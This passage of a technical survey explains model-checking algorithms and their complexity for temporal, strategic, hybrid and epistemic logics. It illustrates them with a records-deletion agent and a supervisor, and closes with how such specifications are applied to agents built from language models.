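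*Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) separates the two readings by using one quantifier for the model's own traces and another for all possible traces. With both, a specification can also require the model to have a trace for every possible sequence of inputs. Without this requirement, the formula about tests could be true only because the modeler left out the inputs on which the agent would have behaved differently.

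### Requiring an explanation

Noninterference forbids a flow of information, but some requirements demand one. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, call a system explainable if an agent always knows what would have changed an outcome. In their example, a recruiter looks for a certain job profile and gender in each round, and an applicant gets an offer if both match. The requirement is:

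G(¬offer → ⋁ K_a((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

Here ⋁ means "for at least one choice of α and β from the applicant's possible attributes", and φ ◇→ ψ means "if φ had been true, ψ might have been true". The whole formula means "whenever the applicant gets no offer, there are two attributes such that the applicant knows that applying with them might have led to an offer".

The counterfactual φ ◇→ ψ is true if, among the traces where φ is true, ψ is true on at least one of those closest to the actual trace. One trace is at least as close as another if it differs from the actual trace only in ways that the other also does. Closeness thus compares three traces and is a hyperproperty.

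Suppose a woman applies for a job in IT when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. If she sees the recruiter's preference afterwards, she knows that applying for sales would have worked, and the requirement holds. If the preference stays hidden, she can't rule out that the recruiter wanted an accountant, so there is no pair of attributes that she knows would have worked. A weaker requirement still holds, K_a(⋁(α ∧ β) ◇→ offer), "the applicant knows that some attributes might have led to an offer".

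The requirement can fail even if the applicant sees everything. For example, it fails if the recruiter wants an accountant and she can't qualify as one, because no change to her own attributes would have helped. A more general version also accepts explanations that mention the recruiter's preference. Designers can rule out explanations the applicant could not act on, such as "if you had been a man", by not counting traces with a different gender as alternatives. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can check all these formulas on finite models. Their proof translates the formulas into a first-order logic that can refer to the same step on different traces.

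## How does a model checker decide whether a specification holds?

We can check a formula by hand on a model with six states, but larger models need an algorithm, and the algorithm depends on the logic. CTL formulas are true or false at states, so a checker can work through the states one by one. For LTL, the checker needs a way to search all the infinite paths without listing them, because LTL formulas are true or false on paths.

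### Labelling states

*Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gives an algorithm for CTL that labels each state with the parts of the formula that are true there. The algorithm starts with the atoms and works up to longer parts, so when it reaches a part such as φ ∧ ψ, it has already labelled the states where φ and ψ are true.

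The algorithm checks E(φ U ψ), "on some path, φ until ψ", by working backward. It labels the states where ψ is true, then repeatedly labels any state where φ is true and that has a transition to a labelled state, until no more states qualify. EF del is the special case where φ is "true" and ψ is del. On the records agent, the search starts from s5, where the record is deleted. It adds s1 and s3, which lead to s5, then s0, then s4, and finally s2. All six states are now labelled, so a deletion is possible from every state.

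A condition before the "until" restricts which states the search can add. For example, E(¬told U del) means that, on some path, the agent is not told of an approval until the record is deleted. The search again starts from s5 and adds s1, but it skips s3, where told is true. It then adds s0, s4 and s2. In the careful variant, only s3 leads to s5, so the search stops immediately and the formula is false at s0.

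For A(φ U ψ), the algorithm follows transitions forward and looks for a loop on which ψ never becomes true. To check AF del ("on every path, the record is eventually deleted") from s0, it first explores s1, s3 and s5 and labels all three. It then explores s2 and s4 and returns to s0, which it has not finished exploring. This loop never passes through s5, so the algorithm does not label s0, s2 or s4.

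The model checker examines every state and transition at most once for each part of the formula. For a formula of length k and a model with n states and m transitions, the time therefore grows as k·(n + m). The records agent has six states and eight transitions, which gives 14k.

Clarke and colleagues also handle fairness assumptions, which CTL cannot express. They restrict A and E to fair paths, on which certain conditions are each true infinitely often. In a finite graph, a state has a fair path exactly if it can reach a loop on which each condition is true somewhere. Suppose the only condition is ok. A path that never deletes a record must eventually go around the loop s0 s2 s4 forever, because no other loop avoids s5. Since ok is never true on that loop, the path is unfair, and AF del is true at s0 under this assumption. Adding fairness does not change the complexity of the algorithm.

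### Searching backward against an opponent

Galimullin and colleagues describe the algorithm for alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which also searches backward but adds a state only if the group C has moves there that force the next state into the set found so far, whatever the other players do. The table shows which states each search adds for the goal F del.

| Round | EF del | ⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩F del | ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F del |
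|---|---|---|---|
| Start | s5 | s5 | s5 |
| 1 | s1, s3 | s3 | s1, s3 |
| 2 | s0 | s1 | none |
| 3 | s4 | s0 | |
| 4 | s2 | s4 | |
| 5 | none | s2 | |

The supervisor's search adds s1 one round late, because the agent may wait in s1 and go to s3 first. The agent's search stops before reaching s0, because the supervisor can refuse the request.

Model checking for ATL is P-complete when players can see the whole state, so an algorithm can run in time polynomial in the size of the model. The model lists the next state for every combination of moves, so ten players with two moves each require 1,024 entries per state.

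### Searching for a counterexample path

For LTL, the checker looks for a path that violates the formula. In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (1986), Vardi and Wolper turn any temporal formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true. To check a specification, the checker builds the automaton for its negation and searches the model for a path that the automaton accepts.

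Take G(req → X ¬del), "always, if there is a request, then at the next step the record is not deleted". Its negation is F(req ∧ X del), "eventually there is a request and the record is deleted at the next step". An automaton for the negation needs three states:

- **Watching**: it can stay here on any label, or move to "request" if the label contains req.
- **Request**: it moves to "violation" if the label contains del, and otherwise gets stuck.
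- **Violation**: it stays here whatever it reads.

It accepts a trace if it can read the whole trace and visit "violation" infinitely often.

The checker explores pairs of an agent state and an automaton state, at most 18 in this example. From (s0, watching), it can reach (s1, watching), then (s5, request), then (s0, violation). The agent can then repeat s0, s1, s5 forever while the automaton stays in "violation". The checker reports this path as a counterexample, from which an engineer can identify the faulty transition, s1→s5. In the careful variant, the automaton gets stuck whenever it guesses that a violation is coming, because no deletion comes directly after a request. The search finds no counterexample, so the formula holds.

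Because the set of pairs is finite, a violated formula always has a counterexample made of a finite route followed by a loop. For F del ("eventually the record is deleted"), the counterexample is the loop s0 s2 s4.

The number of states in the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and so can the checking time. The time grows only linearly with the size of the model. Clarke and colleagues gave the exponential growth as their reason for not using a linear-time logic. It is often manageable, because people tend to write short formulas about large models. The checker can also generate pairs as it needs them instead of storing the whole automaton, which requires only polynomial memory.

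### Too many states

The size of the model is usually the larger problem. Twenty yes-or-no variables give 2^20 = 1,048,576 states. The records agent has only six states, but ten copies running side by side have 6^10 = 60,466,176. This growth is called state explosion. An algorithm that is linear in the number of states is exponential in the number of components, and an engineer would measure the system's size in components. In 1986, Clarke and colleagues expected their method to be useful for up to a few thousand states.

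In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) checked a circuit model with more than 10^20 states without listing them. They represent a set of states by a condition on the variables. For example, the condition "the first variable is true" describes 524,288 of the 1,048,576 states above. At each step of the backward search, the checker takes the condition for the current set and computes the condition for all states that lead into that set.

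They store each condition as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests the variables in a fixed order and ends in "true" or "false". Tests that lead to the same remaining question share a node. For a given order of the variables, every condition has exactly one such diagram, so the checker can easily tell when a round has added nothing new.

The order in which a diagram tests the variables can greatly affect its size. Suppose the 20 variables record, for each of ten files, whether someone has approved its deletion and whether the agent has deleted it. We want to represent the set of states in which the agent has deleted exactly the approved files. If the diagram tests each file's approval and then its deletion before moving to the next file, it has 32 nodes. If it tests all ten approvals first, it has 3,071 nodes, because it must record every approval before it tests any deletion. Burch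 and colleagues caution that decision diagrams do not prevent state explosion in every case.

Another method avoids checking every order of steps when the order makes no difference. If ten agents each take one independent step, there are 1,024 combinations of who has already moved, but a checker that follows one order visits only 11 of them. Skipping the other combinations is safe only if the specification does not depend on them, and the method doesn't help when all components move at once.

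Bounded model checking looks only for counterexamples of up to a chosen number of steps. The checker writes a propositional formula with a separate copy of every variable for each step. The formula requires the first copy to describe the initial state, each later copy to follow from the previous one by a transition, and the resulting path to violate the specification. A general-purpose solver then searches for truth values that satisfy the formula. With a bound of two steps, it finds the history s0 s1 s5, which violates G(req → X ¬del).

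If the solver finds no counterexample, a longer one may still exist. In the careful variant, every state is reachable within three steps, so every transition appears on some path of four steps. A violation of this formula is a single transition, so a bound of four is enough to settle it. For large systems, a bound known to be sufficient may be too high to use.

### Checking names

Naming states adds very little computation as long as each name always refers to the same state. Franceschet and de Rijke's *Model Checking for Hybrid Logics* extends the labelling algorithm to nominals, which each name one state, and to the operator @. To evaluate @i φ ("φ holds at the state named i"), the checker looks up whether φ is true at that state. If it is, the checker labels every state with @i φ, and otherwise it labels none.

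If i names s0 and j names s5, the checker labels s0 with i, then s4 and s5 with EX i. Since s5 has that label, all six states get @j EX i, which means "at the state named j, some next state is the one named i". The time still grows as k·(n + m). The past operators don't change this, because the checker can follow the transitions in reverse. Franceschet and de Rijke also allow an "until" that requires φ at every state between two points, whichever route leads from one to the other. Including this operator raises the bound to k·n·m.

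The method doesn't work with the binder ↓, which gives the current state a temporary name. To check ↓x.AG EF x ("call this state x; from every reachable state, the agent can reach x"), the algorithm would have to start by labelling states with the smallest part, x. But it can't label any state with x until ↓x has fixed which state x names.

Franceschet and de Rijke's algorithm therefore makes a separate pass for each state. The checker lets x name s0, labels the states with EF x and AG EF x, and records whether AG EF x is true at s0. It then erases every label that depends on x, lets x name s1, and starts again. It can keep the labels for parts of the formula that don't contain x.

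This takes twelve passes in the two-copy model from the discussion of names, where a deletion leads permanently to the copies t0 to t5. When x names s0, only s0, s2 and s4 can reach it, and from each of them the agent can still delete the record, so AG EF x is false at s0. When x names t0, every state can reach it, so AG EF x is true at t0. After all twelve passes, ↓x.AG EF x is false at the six original states, where the agent can still lose the record, and true at the six copies, where the record is already gone.

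If one binder occurs inside another, the checker needs a full set of inner passes for each outer pass. For example, the formula ↓x.EX ↓y.@x AX y means "call this state x; some next state, call it y, is the only next state of x". It is true at s2, s3, s4 and s5 and false at s0 and s1, where the supervisor or the agent has a choice. To evaluate it, the checker tries six states for x and, for each, six for y.

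If r is the greatest depth to which binders are nested, the time grows as k·(n + m)·n^r. For the records agent, this gives:

| Nesting depth r | Bound on the time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14k |
| 1 | 84k |
| 2 | 504k |
| 3 | 3,024k |

For a fixed depth, model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model. But on a model with 1,048,576 states, a single binder multiplies the time bound by more than a million.

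Symbolic methods can avoid the separate passes. Biologists use ↓x.AG EF x to find attractors, which are sets of states that a cell cannot leave and in which every state can reach every other. *Boolean network sketches* (Beneš, Brim and colleagues, 2023) checks such formulas on models in which each component of a cell is either on or off. Its decision diagrams have extra variables for the state that x names, so one computation covers all possible values of x. The largest model had 321 variables, and so more than 10^96 possible states, and no computation took more than ten minutes on an ordinary workstation.

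The labelling algorithm also finds every state where a formula is true, although model checkers usually report only whether it is true in the given initial states. *Antelope* describes a hybrid model checker that reports all the states where the formula is true. The states where ↓x.AG EF x is false are those from which an agent can still do something irreversible.

### Why nested binders are hard

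Franceschet and de Rijke prove that model checking with ↓ is PSPACE-complete when there is no limit on nesting. Polynomial memory is enough because the checker stores only its table of labels and the current meaning of each name. To show that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, they translate quantified Boolean formulas into it. An example of such a formula is "for every truth value of x there is a truth value of y such that x and y are equal". Deciding whether these formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

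The translation uses a model with three states, named home, true and false. Transitions lead from home to each of the other two. Choosing a truth value for x becomes going from home to one of these states and naming it x:

- "There is an x" becomes @home EX ↓x.
- "For every x" becomes @home AX ↓x.
- "x is true" becomes @x true, and "x is false" becomes @x false.

The statement about x and y turns into:

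@home AX ↓x.@home EX ↓y.((@x true ∧ @y true) ∨ (@x false ∧ @y false))

"From home, whichever next state we call x, we can return home and choose a next state to call y, such that x and y are both the state named true or both the state named false." This holds because we can choose y after seeing x. If we swap the quantifiers, we must choose y before seeing x, and the formula is false. The model has three states however long the Boolean formula is, so all the difficulty of model checking comes from the specification.

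Restricting the formulas helps more than restricting the models. *On the complexity of hybrid logics with binders* (ten Cate and Franceschet, 2005) shows that the problem stays PSPACE-complete even if no state has more than two next states. *The Complexity of Hybrid Logics over Restricted Frame Classes* (Schneider, 2007) shows the same for several other kinds of model, including linear time.

The problem becomes easier if formulas avoid patterns such as ↓x.AX ↓y, where a binder contains a "for every" operator that contains another binder. For logics with one-step operators, it is then NP-complete: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time but may take much longer to find one. In the translation above, a formula that only chooses "some" next state needs one good guess for all its names, while a formula that alternates "every" and "some" needs an answer to each possible choice.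 The problem becomes harder if binders and jumps may occur inside path formulas. For hybrid versions of CTL*, Kernberger and Lange report complexities from polynomial space to non-elementary.

### Checking a changed model

LAMB adds model updates to ATL with nominals. It has no binder, and its model checking is P-complete. To check [π]φ ("after the update π, φ"), the algorithm applies π and then checks φ on the updated model. A formula of length k contains at most k updates, and each adds at most one state, so the model grows by at most k states.

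Finding an update is harder than checking one. Galimullin and colleagues prove that deciding whether some series of updates up to a given size makes a formula true is NP-complete. Their proof uses a model with one state where every atom is false. An update can make any of these atoms true, so finding a successful update amounts to finding truth values that satisfy an arbitrary Boolean formula. Model checking becomes PSPACE-complete if a LAMB formula may also require that φ be true whichever of two updates someone makes.

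### Is the specification consistent?

If a specification contradicts itself, every agent fails it, so no update can make an agent satisfy it. A satisfiability test can detect the contradiction, but for logics with names this test can be far harder than model checking because it does not start from a given model.

*A Road-map on Complexity for Hybrid Logics* (Areces, Blackburn and Marx, 1999) shows that satisfiability for basic modal logic stays in PSPACE when nominals and @ are added. But adding even one nominal to tense logic, which has operators for both future and past, raises the complexity of satisfiability from PSPACE to EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The nominal can name a state that has a transition to every other state that matters. With a past operator, the formula can require each newly reached state to have the named state as a predecessor. The formula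 can then impose a condition on all states, which tense logic cannot do without the nominal.

The binder makes satisfiability undecidable in general, as ten Cate and Franceschet prove with a tiling problem. The problem is to decide whether a finite set of square tile types with colored edges can cover an infinite grid so that the colors of neighboring tiles match. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles. A hybrid formula can describe such a grid by requiring that going up, right, down and left from any point x can lead back to x. An algorithm for satisfiability would therefore also solve the tiling problem.

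The undecidability proof needs only one temporary name and no nested binders. It relies on formulas in which a "for every" operator contains a binder that contains another "for every" operator. If we exclude this pattern from the logic with one-step operators, satisfiability becomes decidable in doubly exponential time. The requirement that an agent can undo every step, AG ↓x.AX EF x, has the pattern. The formula ↓x.AG EF x does not, because its binder is at the front. We can replace x with a new nominal i and test i ∧ AG EF i, which is satisfiable exactly when the original formula is.

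Names often take much less computation to handle when time is linear. A formula with past and future operators can require an ordinary atom to be true exactly once, and the atom then serves as a nominal. The table gives results that Franceschet and colleagues prove or collect.

| Operators | Satisfiability on linear time | Satisfiability on arbitrary graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nominals, @, future and past | NP-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
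| Nominals, @, until and since | PSPACE-complete (points numbered 0, 1, 2, …) | EXPTIME-complete |
| ↓ and future only | NP-complete | undecidable |
| ↓, @, future and past | non-elementary | undecidable |

Trees fall in between. Satisfiability for CTL without names takes exponential time. Weber proves that on trees, satisfiability for hybrid CTL with one temporary name is complete for doubly exponential time, and that a second name makes the problem non-elementary. Kara and colleagues extend the one-name logic by letting a path quantifier apply to a combination of conditions, as in E(F p ∧ F q), which means "on some path, eventually p and eventually q". The extension adds no expressive power, but its formulas can be exponentially shorter. Its satisfiability problem is complete for triply exponential time.

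We can avoid undecidability by asking whether any model in a finite family satisfies the specification. Beneš and colleagues did this to find a model of how certain leukemia cells survive. They started with all networks of 18 components that fit what biologists know about the connections, then removed those that violated any requirement. Their first specification left about 9.1 billion networks, and a stricter one left 378. If none had been left, the requirements would have contradicted each other or the assumed connections. An engineer could apply the same method to all agents with a given set of states and atoms. If none of them meets the specification, a larger agent still might.

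Even a consistent specification can be useless for a particular agent. Suppose someone writes G((req ∧ del) → told), "always, if there is a request and the record is deleted, the agent has been told of an approval", to make the agent wait. The records agent satisfies this formula only because req and del are never true at the same state. An engineer can catch the mistake by also checking EF(req ∧ del), "on some path, a request and a deletion eventually occur at the same step". This second formula is false at s0, so the first places no restriction on the agent.

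## What does it cost to check knowledge?

The algorithms for temporal logic label single states or follow single paths, so they can't directly evaluate K_a φ, which depends on every history that agent a can't distinguish from the actual one. Listing these histories is impractical because their number can grow without limit. But if φ concerns only the present and the future, its truth depends only on the state in which a history ends, so a checker only has to track which states the agent considers possible.

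### Tracking the possible states

Suppose the agent has perfect recall and a clock. The checker starts with a set that contains only the initial state. After each step, it takes all successors of the states in the set and keeps those that look the same to the agent as the actual new state. The records agent sees every atom except ok, so it goes through these sets:

| States the agent considers possible | What it may see next, and the new set |
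|---|---|
| {s0} | req: {s1, s2} |
| {s1, s2} | told: {s3}; ref: {s4}; del: {s5} |
| {s3} | del: {s5} |
| {s4} | idle: {s0} |
| {s5} | idle: {s0} |

Only five sets arise. The checker pairs each set with the actual state, giving a new model with six states, such as (s1, {s1, s2}). In this model, K_a ok is true wherever ok is true at every state in the set, so it is true at (s3, {s3}) and false at (s1, {s1, s2}). The checker can then treat K_a ok as an ordinary atom and check G(X del → K_a ok) like any LTL formula. This formula means that whenever the agent deletes the record at the next step, it knows now that an approval exists. The checker finds the violation on the transition from (s1, {s1, s2}) to (s5, {s5}).

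The records agent is an easy case because every observation after a request reveals the exact state. In the worst case, a model with 20 states has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty sets of states. The checker can avoid storing them all by following one path at a time and remembering only the current state and the current set, which takes 20 bits. Polynomial memory is therefore enough for formulas that combine one agent's knowledge with future operators, as it is for LTL without knowledge.

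If the agent has perfect recall but no clock, the checker also has to add every state that the agent could have reached without noticing a step. For an overseer who sees only deletions and has no clock, the set of possible states alternates between {s0, s1, s2, s3, s4} and {s5}.

### Formulas that look back

This method fails for formulas with past operators. After both s0 s1 s3 s5 and s0 s1 s5, the records agent's set of possible states is {s5}. But K_a Y told, "the agent knows that an approval had reached it at the previous step", is true after the first history and false after the second. The checker therefore has to pair each possible state with the value of told one step earlier.

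Bollig and colleagues construct such sets of pairs for all combinations of past and future operators. The note may need one bit for each past operator. With 20 states and ten past operators, there can be 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 pairs, and so 2^20,480 sets of pairs. Storing just one of these sets takes memory exponential in the length of the formula. They prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete even with one agent and one occurrence of K_a, so no method can avoid exponential memory use in general.

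In the proof, an observer reads a description of a tiled grid, row by row, in which each row has 2^m tiles. The model can also mark any two tiles, but the observer can't see the marks. The formula K_a(pair → match) means "the observer knows that if the marks are on vertically adjacent tiles, their colors match". The formula uses past operators to compare column numbers and so identify vertical neighbors. Since the observer considers every placement of the marks possible, this one formula tests all vertical neighbors at once. Checking it therefore solves a tiling problem that is EXPSPACE-complete.

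Most requirements need far less. The formula for bounded diagnosis, G(f → F≤D K_a O f), has one past operator inside K_a, and that operator requires only one bit, which records whether a fault has occurred. A modeler can add this bit to the model as a hidden atom, which removes the past operator from the formula and at most doubles the number of states.

### One agent's knowledge of another's

Checking nested knowledge of different agents requires more than one set per agent. For example, let b be the supervisor, who sees only ok. The formula K_a(K_b ok ∨ K_b ¬ok) means that the agent knows that the supervisor knows whether an approval exists.

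After s0 s1, the agent's set is {s1, s2} and the supervisor's set is {s1}. The checker must also evaluate the part in parentheses at s2, which requires the set the supervisor would have had after a refusal, {s2}. Neither stored set contains this information, so the checker must instead store a set of pairs for the agent, s1 with {s1} and s2 with {s2}. The part in parentheses is true for both pairs, so the formula is true.

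With n states, there are up to 2^n sets for the supervisor, which gives up to n·2^n pairs and 2^(n·2^n) sets of pairs for the agent. For 20 states, 2^(n·2^n) has more than six million digits. Checking a formula that begins K_b K_a K_b requires sets of pairs that contain sets of pairs, which adds another exponential. Repeating the same agent, as in K_a K_a ok, adds nothing, because an agent has the same knowledge after all the histories it can't tell apart.

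The alternation depth k of a formula counts these layers. It is 1 for K_a ok and K_a K_a ok, and 2 for K_a K_b ok. In *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, Laura Bozzelli, Bastien Maubert and Aniello Murano determine how much memory is needed at each depth. Their algorithm evaluates the innermost knowledge operators on the enlarged model, replaces them with new atoms, and repeats until one layer is left. It can generate the last layer's sets as needed, so the memory bound for k layers has k − 1 nested exponentials. The corresponding complexity class is (k − 1)-EXPSPACE, which is PSPACE for k = 1 and EXPSPACE for k = 2. If k has no limit, the problem is non-elementary.

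They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even with two agents and one fixed formula for each depth. The difficulty can therefore come entirely from the model. With nested binders, it can come from the formula instead, since they are hard to check even on a model with three states.

### How memory changes the cost

The table gives the results for formulas with future operators. "Common" means that the formulas may also contain common knowledge. "PH-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP and lies within PSPACE.

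| What the agents remember | CTL with knowledge | LTL or CTL* with knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (common) | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Only the clock (common) | PH-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Everything, alternation depth k | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete |
| Everything (common) | undecidable | undecidable |
| Everything, with a clock but no learning (common) | PH-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |

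Checking knowledge takes little extra computation for agents without memory, because the checker only has to compare states that look alike to the agent. The same method works for an agent that remembers its last n states, but the model grows exponentially with n.

A clock alone makes CTL harder to check. Suppose a blind agent with a clock does not know which of five loops the system is in, and the loops have 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 states. There are only 39 states, but the set of possible states repeats only every 15,015 steps. The hardness proof uses such loops to run through all truth values of a Boolean formula. *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2019), a conference version of the work, stated that this case is PSPACE-complete, relying on an earlier paper by Xiaowei Huang and Ron van der Meyden. In the later version, Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano correct this. Van der Meyden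 confirmed to them that the proof in the earlier paper establishes only the weaker bound, so the exact complexity is open.

The last row assumes that agents do not learn, so each agent's set depends only on what it knew at the start and on the number of steps. The checker can keep one set for each initial state and compute every agent's knowledge from these, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested, so even common knowledge can be checked. But few useful agents satisfy the assumption, and the records agent does not.

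Checking common knowledge is undecidable for agents that remember everything (perfect recall), because common knowledge depends on chains of histories of any length, in which each history looks the same as the next to some member of the group. Agents that must act at the same step need common knowledge, so no general algorithm can check whether agents with perfect recall meet this requirement.

### Requiring knowledge is cheaper than forbidding it

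These bounds are for the hardest formulas of each depth, and many requirements are much easier to check. To refute "the agent deletes a record only when it knows that an approval exists", a checker only needs to find two histories that look the same to the agent, one that leads to a deletion at the next step and one that ends without an approval. It can search for both at once by moving through pairs of states. The records agent has at most 36 pairs, and a model with 20 states has at most 400. From (s0, s0), the search reaches (s1, s2), where ok is false at s2 and the first history can continue from s1 to s5.

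Checking a requirement with K_a K_b involves three histories, so a model with 20 states gives at most 8,000 triples of states. Cohen and Lomuscio turn this idea into an algorithm for "positive" formulas in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*. Positive formulas may require knowledge but never ignorance. In them, negation applies only to atoms, and the only temporal operators are Y and H, which refer to the past. The algorithm takes time at most n^(2m) for a model with n states and a formula of length m. For a fixed formula, this is polynomial in the size of the model, however often the formula switches between agents.

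In their example protocol, a sender waits some number of days and then sends a bit over a channel that delivers it either at once or after one day. The sender does not see the delivery, but one day after sending, it knows that the bit has arrived. In general, once the receiver has held the bit for n days, K_b K_a ("the receiver knows that the sender knows") holds when nested n times. For this six-state model with n = 1, the new bound is 6^12, about 2.2 billion steps, compared with at least 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19, for the older algorithms. For n = 2, the new bound is about 10^14, and the older one is a tower of four exponentials.

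One positive requirement is that two agents commit to a plan only if each knows the plan and knows that the other knows it. Bounded diagnosis is also positive if the model has an atom for "a fault has occurred" and we write the requirement as "whenever a fault occurred D steps ago, the observer knows that one has occurred".

Opacity, the requirement that an observer never learns a secret, is not positive. To show that the observer does know the secret, the checker must rule out every history that looks the same but lacks the secret, so it must again track sets of possible states. Cohen and Lomuscio's bound for formulas that only forbid knowledge is exponential in the size of the model. Formulas that both require and forbid knowledge, such as K_a ¬K_b p ("the agent knows that the overseer does not know p"), can add further exponentials. The formulas in Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano's hardness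 proof have this mixed form.

Since more memory never reduces what an agent knows, an engineer checking a positive formula can also start with the check without memory, which takes less computation, and run the check with memory only if the first one fails. This shortcut is unsafe for opacity.

### Tools, and a protocol by numbers

Choosing a tool means accepting its assumptions about what agents remember. MCMAS, one of the most widely used model checkers for multi-agent systems, treats agents as having no memory. MCK also supports agents with only a clock and agents with perfect recall, with or without a clock. A requirement that depends on what an agent saw earlier can therefore fail in MCMAS and hold in MCK with perfect recall, even though both tools work correctly.

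MCMAS can also check what agents are able to bring about, and so can a third tool, STV. In *VITAMIN*, Ferrando and Malvone (2024) argue that both are hard to extend to new logics and hard to use without training in formal methods. Their tool, VITAMIN, keeps the logic, the model and the checking algorithm in separate modules. It covers temporal logics and logics of strategic ability, and untrained users can describe the agents, states and moves by answering one question at a time. Ferrando and Malvone deliberately publish no benchmarks, and their walkthrough uses only two agents and four states, so it is too early to say whether the modular design works for large systems.

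The protocol of the three dining cryptographers shows what such a tool computes. The payer is one of the cryptographers or the NSA, and three coins can each land in two ways, so there are 4 × 8 = 32 possible situations. In 24 of these, the first cryptographer did not pay. In each of them, she knows she didn't pay and sees two of the coins. That leaves three possible payers and two possible results for the third coin, so she considers six situations possible before the announcements.

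The announcements shrink this set. If the NSA paid, which is the case in eight of the 24 situations, only one possibility remains. In the other 16, two remain, with a different colleague paying in each, so she knows that a colleague paid but not which one. The requirement therefore holds in all 24 situations. As long as the coins and announcements stay in view, her last observation contains everything she needs, and a tool without memory is enough. With 20 cryptographers in a ring, however, there are 21 × 2^20 = 22,020,096 situations, so the number of states becomes a problem even for this simple kind of knowledge.

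### Strategies for players who see different things

Alur and colleagues announced that model checking for alternating-time temporal logic is undecidable when players have incomplete information and perfect recall. They relied on unpublished work by Yannakakis, and other papers repeated the result for years before Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. The proof needs only three players and a formula of the form ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G safe, which means "players 1 and 2 can ensure that the system is always safe".

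The proof makes the two players simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an unlimited tape. Each cell of the tape corresponds to a different history, and the third player's moves determine which history occurs. The histories of a given length together describe the whole tape at one moment. A separator history lies between the histories of any two neighboring cells. Player 1 cannot distinguish it from the history of the cell on its left, and player 2 cannot distinguish it from the history of the cell on its right. A player must make the same move after histories that look the same to that player, and this carries information from each cell to the next. Any move that does not fit the machine's program leads to an unsafe state. The two players can therefore keep the system safe forever if and only if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether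 it halts.

In this construction, each of the two players sees an atom that the other can't see. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove in *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem becomes decidable if the players' observations are hierarchical, meaning that we can rank the players so that each sees at least as much as those below. Someone designing a team of overseers could use this result. An algorithm can decide what two overseers can ensure together if the senior one sees everything the junior one sees, but there may be no such algorithm if each has a private log.

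### Neural components and degrees of belief

All these methods need a finite model that specifies what each agent sees in each state. This is uncertain for an agent that contains a neural network. Suppose the supervisor writes decisions in ordinary English, and a network reads each message and outputs told or ref. If the network might misread a refusal as an approval, we must add a state s7 in which the agent sees told but no approval exists. The careful agent, which deletes a record only after it sees told, then considers both s3 and s7 possible. It no longer knows that an approval exists, so it violates G(X del → K_a ok) every time it deletes a record.

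One possible misreading, however rare, is therefore enough to rule out the knowledge. To restore it, someone has to prove that the network never outputs "told" for a refusal, however the refusal is worded.

The alternative is to replace knowledge with a probability. Suppose the network misreads one refusal in a hundred as an approval and never misreads an approval. When the network reads an approval, the probability that the supervisor gave one is about 0.99 if the supervisor approves half of all requests, but only about 0.5 if the supervisor approves one request in a hundred.

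Requirements about probabilities are harder to check than requirements about knowledge. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2016) proves that, even with only one agent, no algorithm can decide in general whether the probability that an agent with perfect recall assigns to an atom p can ever exceed a given number. This result covers, for example, the requirement that an observer never becomes more than 95% confident of a secret.

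The number of sets of possible states is finite, but an agent that receives a long series of noisy signals can arrive at infinitely many different probabilities. The proof uses a known undecidable problem about probabilistic automata, which read a word and change state at random. The problem is to decide whether some word leads to an accepting state with a probability above a given number. The proof treats the letters as the agent's observations and keeps the automaton's state hidden from the agent. The probability the agent assigns to the hidden state being accepting then equals the automaton's probability of accepting the word read so far.

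Checking is difficult for a different reason when the agent is blind, meaning that it has only a clock. Whether such an agent's probability for p ever equals a given number depends on the Skolem problem, which asks whether a sequence ever reaches zero when each term is a fixed combination of earlier terms, as in the Fibonacci sequence. When van der Meyden and Patra wrote, the problem had been open since the 1930s.

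Both obstacles come from temporal operators that cover an unlimited number of steps. If a requirement covers only a fixed number of steps, such as "within the first 100 steps, the observer never becomes more than 95% confident of the secret", a checker can in principle compute the probability after every possible series of observations.

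## How are such specifications used on agents built from language models?

If a language model chooses the records agent's moves, nobody can write down the agent's transitions in advance. Whether the agent waits at s1 depends on the model's whole context and on random sampling, and may change with the next version of the model. Model checking needs a finite graph, so engineers instead use a log of what the agent did, a graph they build by hand, or a sample of runs.

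### What stands in for the missing model

Barke and Murali propose describing each run as a log of events, such as user messages, tool calls and the tools' responses. A tool call is a language model's request to run a program, such as one that deletes a record. Designers decide which events to record, and agents that produce the same logs satisfy the same specifications.

Whether a run satisfies a specification can also depend on choices made in logging it. Suppose a file must be released before anyone acquires it again, and an agent holding a file passes the work to a sub-agent, which also acquires the file. The run satisfies the rule if the log places the first agent's release before the sub-agent starts, but violates it if the log places the release after the sub-agent finishes.

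Real model checking is possible when the agent's graph is built by hand. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) defines an agent as a Kripke structure and lets a language model make every choice that the structure leaves open. LTL constraints narrow these choices further, and one forbids the agent from using its test data during training. A program enforces the constraints by rejecting forbidden choices and sampling again.

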